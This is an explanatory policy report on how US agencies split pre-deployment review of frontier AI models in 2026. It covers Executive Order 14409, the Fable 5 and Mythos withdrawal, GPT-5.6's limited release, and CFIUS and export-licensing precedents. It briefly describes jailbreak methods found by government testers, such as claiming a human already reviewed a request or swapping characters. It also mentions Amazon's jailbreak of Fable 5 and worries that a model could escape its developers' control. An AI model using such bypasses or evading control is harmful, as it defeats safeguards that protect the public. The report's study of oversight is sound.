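# Dividing pre-deployment review of frontier AI models among government agencies

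## What pre-deployment review is and which agencies are involved

Pre-deployment review of an AI model is an examination that a government carries out or commissions before the developer releases the model. The term does not cover the tests that developers routinely run on their own models. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Officials mostly worry that such a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and some also worry that it could escape its developers' control.

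In the United States, pre-deployment review quickly went from a marginal idea to one discussed in the White House. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and that spring Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. One agency, the Food and Drug Administration, judges new drugs. Any American review of AI models would have to be divided among several departments, because the people who can test the models, the secret information needed to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one, and the legal power to stop a release are not all in the same one.

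### Frontier models and the ways to release them

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, and notes that this makes the term a moving benchmark. A model can stop counting as frontier when a better one appears.

Because the frontier keeps moving, it is hard to write into a rule, so governments have looked for something to measure. One earlier proposal used computing power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, above which a model would face extra scrutiny. Belfield acknowledged that a threshold based on a model's capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn those capabilities only after training or even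 after release, whereas they know the size of a training run in advance. President Trump chose a capability threshold in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so a model that led the world in biology but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

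"Release" is just as slippery, since a developer can let a model out in several ways.

- **To partners.** A developer gives a few chosen organisations early use of the model. These trusted partners might be security firms or operators of power grids, who can repair their own systems before attackers get the same tool.
- **By paid access.** Customers use the model over the internet while it stays on computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off.
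- **As downloadable weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever has them has the model. Anyone can copy them, run them privately and strip out the safeguards, and nobody can call them back.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, reviewers can no longer keep the model from anyone, so a later assessment can only provide information. For example, US government testers assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published its weights on June 16, 2026, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department.

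What counts as "before" deployment also depends on the form of release. The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". That period ends when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public launch.

### Advice, conditions and a block

A review can produce three quite different things, and much confusion about the American system comes from treating them as one.

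When a review is advisory, the developer decides how to respond to the findings. Government testers who worked with Anthropic found that a user could bypass its models' safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), although nobody had ordered it to.

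Conditions are safeguards or limits on access that a developer accepts in return for clearance. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for those expecting an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

A block stops a release or reverses it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but in practice it took the models away from the public, as the Center for American Progress wrote. Fable 5 was already on sale, so this was strictly a recall, but it still illustrates the power to block.

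A clause in the order provides that nothing in its review section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A writer in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But the three outcomes are harder to separate in a negotiation than on paper, because a developer's view of "advice" depends a good deal on what other officials can do. OpenAI was free to refuse the request of June 26, but it knew about the June 12 action against Anthropic, which the Center for American Progress reads as an implicit threat behind every later request.

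Belfield's paper had described a more formal version, a "release gate" at which regulators would authorise deployment based on independent tests. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulators could require further tests, stronger safeguards or additional training. Such a gate would produce clearances, conditions and blocks under one procedure. In 2026 the United States had parts of all three, divided among different government bodies.

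### What each agency brings

**Commerce** holds two of the main parts of pre-deployment review. The first is a testing centre that has had three names since 2023, when it began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order kept the old statutory definition for the time being, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* points out. Sources use different names for the centre depending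 on when they were written.

CAISSI's strength is its testing experience. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, and it had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers sometimes gave it versions with reduced safeguards, so that testers could measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Under the same mandate, it is industry's primary point of contact in government and is responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. It therefore has to protect both national security and the competitive position of the companies it tests.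 It works by voluntary agreement, and SecureWorld notes that it has no permanent legal standing. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a NIST centre by statute under a different name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The second agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign actors who might use them against the United States. Unlike CAISI, it can impose requirements that companies must obey. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit for AI models, and notes that in May 2025 the bureau rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

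**The National Security Agency (NSA)**, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It knows from its own work what a skilled attack looks like, and much of that knowledge is secret. This is why Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director decide where the classified threshold lies. The agency has mixed interests in a model that finds software flaws, because each flaw is both a danger to repair in the networks it defends and a possible way into foreign ones.

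**The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the private operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives, but only to federal agencies. It contributes to a review its knowledge of the organizations that would be affected. The order assigns it to get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, where patches can take a long time to arrive.

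**Treasury** protects the financial system, an attractive target for attackers. The order puts it in charge of a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Treasury has no comparable record of testing AI models, but it has long experience running interagency security cases through foreign-investment review.

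The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. Judging reliably whether a model's answer reveals a weapons secret requires access to weapon designs, and most people with that access work for the department or its contractors. The department also has computing resources. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* lists national laboratory supercomputers and cloud-based AI training environments among the assets the department was to identify for scientific use.

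**Health and Human Services** includes the National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which responds to outbreaks. Its scientists are well placed to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would help a novice or only repeat what is in textbooks.

Executive Order 14409 names neither the Department of Energy nor the Department of Health and Human Services, because its threshold measures only hacking. A clause about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate" could still involve them. Energy is on NIST's list of CAISSI's partners, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed it to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. Health and Human Services is not on the partner list, though the list is not exhaustive. Its absence from both the order and the list is odd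 for a government that counts biological weapons among the chief risks.

**The director of national intelligence** oversees the intelligence agencies and can say what foreign states are trying to steal, copy or build. The June order gave the office no named role. In October Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, at the head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other three leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and none comes from Commerce, where the testers are. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the charter gives the group 120 days and that its first act was to commission a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control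 and accountability". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, according to the White House, the group discussed no new laws or rules.

**The White House offices** that matter most are the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy, and the president's science and technology adviser. They are useful because their closeness to the president lets them bring departments into line, but they are not testing laboratories. They are responsible for the president's programme as a whole, which in 2026 included both security and a promise not to slow American AI companies down.

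### Leading, consulting, agreeing

Once several agencies have a part, the wording of each part matters. Four terms do most of the work.

The **lead agency** runs a case, keeps the record and deals with the applicant, as Treasury does in foreign-investment cases. Executive Order 14409 does not make clear which agency leads. It assigns the design of the voluntary framework jointly to Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Congressional Research Service lists the lead agency first for each task, with the NSA leading on pre-release access and Treasury on the disclosure of models to the government, but these appear to be parts of the same job.

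**Consultation** requires an agency to ask for another agency's view but not to follow it. The NSA's director sets the threshold "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, and may overrule all of them.

**Concurrence** means another agency must agree before a decision takes effect, so that agency has a veto. If Trump had written "with the concurrence of" CISA, the NSA could not have set a threshold that CISA opposed.

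**Escalation** passes a disagreement upwards. In export licensing, a dispute among officials can climb through a series of committees as far as the president.

### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A **false clearance** lets through a model that should have been held. For example, testers might miss an ability that a criminal gang then uses to shut down a hospital network. A **false hold** keeps back a model that should have been released. Critics consider the June 12 action a false hold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, apparently the result of a report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards, with no formal testing or agreed threshold behind it. This is a strong objection to the procedure, but whether the hold was false depends on what the models could do. Even the Center for American Progress, a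 critic of the administration, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate.

Holding more models reduces false clearances but increases false holds, and the choice of agency matters because agencies may weigh these errors differently. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *C* the harm from a false clearance and *H* the harm from a false hold. If an agency can only hold or clear a model, holding has the lower expected harm when *pC* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(*C* + *H*). A hypothetical agency that protects hospitals and power grids might count a false clearance as 99 times worse than a false hold, so it should hold any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Another, responsible for the health of the industry, might count a false clearance as only 4 times worse, which puts its threshold at 20 per cent. If both agree on the facts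 and put a model's chance of being dangerous at 5 per cent, the first should hold it and the second should clear it.

Better testing reduces disagreement between the agencies because it pushes *p* towards zero or one, where both reach the same answer. Conditions on release also help, since a limited release can remove much of the danger with fewer drawbacks than a full hold. Laboratory results will not resolve the remaining disagreement, which is about weights that come from the agencies' mandates.

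### Older screens and the questions they share

American agencies have divided decisions of this sort before, and four older screens offer evidence on how it goes.

- **Foreign-investment review:** the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments in American businesses for security risk.
- **Export licensing:** the Bureau of Industry and Security rules on applications to send sensitive goods and technology abroad, after other departments have had their say.
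- **Encryption review:** exporters of certain encryption products submit technical details to Commerce and the NSA before they sell abroad.
- **Telecom licensing:** the Federal Communications Commission asks a committee of security agencies, which officials call Team Telecom, for advice on applicants with foreign owners.

The designers of each had to decide who tests, who makes the decision and whether anyone else must agree, when the decision is due and what happens if the deadline is missed, and who can check the decision afterwards (a court, Congress or the public). A review of frontier models raises the same four questions.

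## How the United States reviewed frontier models in 2026

American officials set out answers to these questions in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Ten days later, they faced their first hard case and handled it outside the order's process, partly because that process did not exist yet.

### From Mythos to the order of June 2

In April, Anthropic released Mythos only to a handful of partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Both companies chose the partners themselves and often included large business customers, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

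On his first day in office, Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. By early May, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials could not agree on how strict the testing should be or whether to make it mandatory, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes several weeks of delay to this infighting. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May. The order it eventually issued was narrower than many in Washington had expected, according to Duque's *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (2026).

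The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model before release. Some in industry wanted 14 days, and the final text allows up to 30. Few developers would have accepted 90 days voluntarily, because the interval between one frontier model and its successor can be shorter than that.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 required Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build the process within 60 days, by August 1. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (acting for the White House chief of staff), the president's science and technology adviser, and Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. Commerce houses the government's model testers, but it had only a consulting role here.

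Paragraph (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of a model's hacking ability. Under the text in the Federal Register, the NSA's director alone sets the threshold, after consultation. Paragraph (b) lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to learn whether a particular model meets the threshold, but it doesn't say which official decides. Presumably the director does, since whoever sets a secret threshold is best placed to judge whether a model meets it. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them.

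Paragraph (b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer can:

- ask whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for secrecy and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who will get the model early.

The order's 30-day period for government access ends when a developer gives the model to security firms, not when it releases the model to the public. Many press accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Suppose a developer plans to give a model to security firms on September 1 and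 to the public on October 15. Under the order, government access could begin on August 2 and the 30 days would end on September 1. If the period were counted from public release, the government would first see the model on September 15, two weeks after the security firms.

Section 3 of Trump's order lets the government examine a model but does not require any official to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. It also does not specify what happens if the examiners find something alarming. A White House official later described the order as barring mandatory licences, but paragraph (c) states only that "this section" does not authorise them. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including Commerce's power over exports, so the Commerce Secretary could still require a licence under a different law. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court.

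The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary review, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that the review would gather sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, which would attract attackers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations worked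 with the company in the weeks before the launch to attack the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Fable 5 had therefore gone through a kind of pre-deployment review, but the review was informal, and nobody has produced a written decision from it.

Relations between the company and the administration were already bad. According to the White House's account in Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without any threat.

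The immediate cause of the June action was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found one in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, Fortune (2026) reported. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

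The events that followed took about a day. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were among those who tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which retells a Politico report. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. A letter from Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

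Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no basis for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Newstimes (2026). Lutnick relied on a provision of the export rules that lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign from American users at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone.

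The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic says that it amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, that it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. Her assessment should be treated with some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report. The officials who spoke to Axios talked less about technical findings than about the company's attitude. They complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic dismissed the problem when it should have paused access.

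One official also gave the broader reason that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration until the government had hardened its own security. This is an argument for giving defenders a head start and has little to do with any particular jailbreak. It would have applied just as well on June 8, before the launch, when the government had its chance to object.

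The government relaxed the ban in stages. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and let it restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, while reserving the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company had resolved the original concerns. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

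DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions for the clearance, including proactively looking for security risks and addressing them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That is a much looser standard than the absence of a working jailbreak.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 nearly ready while Fable 5 was off the market. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

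A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results broadly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of three models in the series, was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. In trials on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete one unaided, and OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level of its risk scale. The limited preview that began on June 26 covered all three models, even Luna, the small and cheap one.

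OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios called the partners government-approved, which implies more government control than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

During the preview, CAISSI, then still called CAISI, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the general release of GPT-5.6. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model generally on July 9. Later that month, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

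### The August framework and the October task force

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

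The framework reportedly covers only closed models, a large departure from the order, which defines covered models by hacking ability alone and would include an open model that passed the threshold. Ramkumar, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), expected the framework to apply mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. During the 30 days, developers' models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported that the review would involve "various administration officials rather than a single office or agency", so the finished framework apparently still has no lead agency.

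Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Intelligence director Jay Clayton leads the force, which also includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, Fortune reported. That is a far wider group than the one that saw the August framework. The force's 120-day term runs into 2027. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic uncertainties about it, including which models it covers.

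### Who decided, and on what record

The cases of June and July look quite different from the process in the order.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | NSA director sets the threshold; nobody rules on release | Lutnick, after talks that included Bessent and Cairncross | Two White House offices made the request; Lutnick sought approval across government |
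| **Evidence** | Classified benchmark | Amazon's report; Commerce also cites its own risk evaluation | Previews for the White House, then CAISI tests |
| **Timing** | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Three days after public release | Partners first, the public 13 days later |
| **Reasons given** | None required | None in the letter | "Mythos-like" ability, through an unnamed source |

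Timing explains some of the mismatch, since on June 12 the order was ten days old and the agencies had until August to produce a benchmark. But the people who acted were also not the ones the order would suggest. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) listed the officials it identified as running AI policy. The list did not include the NSA's director, who has the most important power in section 3. At the top was Lutnick, whose department has only a consultative role under the order. Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing models, yet he took Amazon's complaint, apparently because companies trusted him. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had moved too slowly. Their dispute is a predictable result of leaving the lead agency unclear.

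The best public evidence about the June 12 decision is testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a House hearing in July. Kessler said the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. A letter to a single company does not need their approval, so Lutnick's use of one left them out of the decision.

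Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the directive and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the danger of letting the model spread. Asked if the bureau had done that analysis itself, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. It is unclear from S&P Global (2026) whether CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak before the letter went out, which it would have had only about a day to do. The testers may already have known the model well enough from their earlier work, but then the government had much the same information before the launch, when by Anthropic's account it approved the release.

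The record for GPT-5.6 is better. Government testers had time with the model, the company's engineers were available to answer questions, and general release came after the tests. But no named official took responsibility for the clearance, and the White House denied that there had been a clearance.

### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public does. Transformer argues that officials had been trying to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used a rule about foreigners knowing that Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans as well. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the removal of the models arbitrary and abrupt.

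Much of the evidence for this view comes from officials' own statements. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the order's pathway. Ramkumar reported that industry executives had already concluded it would be risky to bypass the review. In July CNBC's sources said that future lists of early partners would need explicit government approval. The phrase "in all but name" understates the government's control during the 18 days when Lutnick's letter expressly required Anthropic to apply for a licence.

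The administration responds that testing and meetings are voluntary and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". It is right about the text of the order, which contains no penalty for staying out, and some facts also support its position. OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. Makers of open models and of less capable closed ones can apparently ignore the process.

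But OpenAI justified the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it was not sure it could launch to everyone on June 26. For a closed model about as good at hacking as Mythos, the critics' description seems more accurate than the administration's from June onwards. A prudent developer of such a model would get the government's assent before launching, whatever the order says. The administration's account holds up for other models.

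This arrangement also lacks a known standard and an identifiable official who must decide, both of which applicants for an ordinary licence usually have. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico it was an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute and on technical grounds. It will remain uncertain whether developers can refuse a request in practice until one with a comparable model does so and launches anyway.

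## How foreign-investment and export reviews run from filing to decision

Proposals for reviewing AI models often borrow from two older U.S. processes, foreign-investment review and export licensing. Both divide the work among several departments and have written rules for resolving disagreements between them. The 2026 model reviews had no such rules. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) clears a purchase only when its members agree, whereas in export licensing a single Commerce Department official can usually overrule the other departments unless one of them appeals.

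### A purchase before CFIUS

Suppose a foreign investment fund agrees to buy an American company that makes software for running power grids. The deal goes to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which was created in 1975 and now works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The committee may consider only the deal's effect on national security.

Treasury chairs the committee. The other permanent members are State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the White House offices for trade and for science and technology. Agriculture joins cases that involve farming, and the committee can bring in others, such as Health and Human Services. The committee therefore includes a wider range of agencies than Executive Order 14409 does.

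Most filing is voluntary. The main exceptions are certain investments in makers of critical technologies and some purchases by investors with substantial foreign-government ownership. But the fund still has good reason to file, because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", meaning that neither the committee nor the president will reopen it unless the parties misstated something material or seriously broke their conditions. The committee can also open a case itself. In 2025 it identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had filed, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine, according to CFIUS's annual report to Congress for that year.

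The voluntary review of AI models offers no such protection, as Anthropic learned when Commerce forced Fable 5 offline.

A fund buying grid software can file a short declaration or a full notice. After a declaration, the committee may clear the deal, ask for a notice, start its own review or tell the parties that it needs more information to decide. It asked for a notice after 36 of the 140 declarations in 2025, so the fund might save a month by starting with a notice.

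| Stage | Time limit | Cases filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment of a declaration** | 30 days | 140 declarations, 92 cleared |
| **Review of a notice** | 45 days | 207 notices |
| **Investigation** | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 114 notices, 8 with the extension |
| **President** | 15 days | 2 decisions |

Treasury normally leads a case with a second agency that knows the business involved. For grid software, that would probably be the Department of Energy. Meanwhile, the director of national intelligence has 30 days under section 721 to prepare a threat assessment. The director has no vote on the committee and no role in deciding policy.

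The committee's regulations divide risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat concerns the buyer: does the fund have the intention and the ability to do harm? Vulnerability concerns the American business and how open it is to misuse, and consequence is the damage to national security if the buyer took advantage. Grid software scores high on the last two whoever buys it, so the case would turn largely on the fund. The same fund could probably buy a bakery without much trouble. (Somebody did file a declaration for a bakery or tortilla business in 2024.)

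A deal that involves critical infrastructure goes on to an investigation unless the committee determines in the first 45 days that the deal will not harm national security. Investigations tend to use all the time allowed. The median case that closed in this stage took 91 days from the start, which is the full 90 days plus one more because a deadline fell on a weekend or holiday.

The committee reported that it cleared 67 per cent of transactions in the first stage, within 30 days for a declaration or 45 for a notice. It seems to have counted each deal once. Only about half of the 347 filings ended in clearance at that stage, because many deals were filed more than once.

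The official averages also leave out days when a lapse in government funding stops the deadlines. Three lapses stopped them for more than 120 days in total. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, found that clearance times generally stayed within historic averages, but a buyer with a case pending on October 1, 2025 waited six extra weeks that those averages exclude.

### Agreement, conditions and the president

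CFIUS clears deals by consensus. Senior officials must certify that no national security concern remains unresolved, so a member with a serious objection can keep the case open. In effect, every member has the right of concurrence that CISA lacks under Executive Order 14409. But a lone objector cannot block the deal, because the president decides if the members remain divided at the end of the investigation. Until then, delay costs the buyer money, which gives the objecting member some bargaining power.

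The committee uses much of that power to negotiate conditions. For the grid company, it might require separate computer networks and a government-approved security officer, and bar the fund's staff from the source code. In 2025 it adopted conditions for 25 of the 207 notices, or about 12 per cent. In 15 of those cases it cleared the deal. In most of the others, the parties were abandoning the deal or the committee was still examining it, and the conditions limited the risk in the meantime.

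Since 2019, Treasury has assigned itself and at least one other agency to monitor each new set of conditions. These agencies receive regular reports, inspect premises and can require outside audits. At the end of 2025, the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. The agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements or sets of conditions.

Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. CFIUS reported two formal findings of noncompliance in 2025, both about the duty to file, and mentioned no fine. It acknowledged that many breaches do not lead to a penalty, because monitors often work with the company to fix the problem. This may well be the quickest way to remove a danger, but it leaves Congress and the public with little evidence of how well companies keep their promises.

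If the committee finds no conditions that would make a deal safe, it can refer the case to the president, who alone can prohibit the purchase. The president must announce the decision publicly. Few cases get that far. Presidents decided nine between 2016 and 2025, a period in which companies filed 2,263 notices. Both of the decisions on 2025 filings prohibited the purchase and ordered the buyer to divest. In seven other cases that year, the parties gave up after the committee either found no adequate conditions or proposed some that they would not accept. (Parties to 51 notices withdrew and refiled, in most cases to gain time for considering conditions.)

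A buyer who expects to lose has little reason to wait for a public order from the president, so counting only presidential prohibitions would badly understate the committee's influence.

### An export application and its dispute ladder

Export licensing begins with the item being exported. Whether an American company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a cloud company abroad, for example, depends on the chip, the country and the customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the power to require a licence comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike earlier export laws, has no expiry date.

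The company applies to Commerce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets out the steps that follow. The bureau has nine days to check the application. It can then decide alone or refer the case to Defense, Energy and State, each of which may review any application but can waive review of the types that do not interest it. Defense is mainly concerned with military uses and Energy with nuclear ones, while State covers the widest range of concerns, from missile technology to crime control. The rules still name the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a reviewer, although it became part of State in 1999.

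Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection, but the applicant still has no licence until Commerce issues one.

When the departments disagree, the case enters the dispute ladder of Executive Order 12981, which Clinton set out in *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

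| Step | Who decides | How | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating Committee** | The chair, a Commerce civil servant | Alone, after hearing Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | 53 |
| **Advisory Committee on Export Policy** | Assistant secretaries of the four departments | Majority vote | 69 |
| **Export Administration Review Board** | The four secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote | 85 |
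| **President** | The president | Alone | Appeal due by day 90 |

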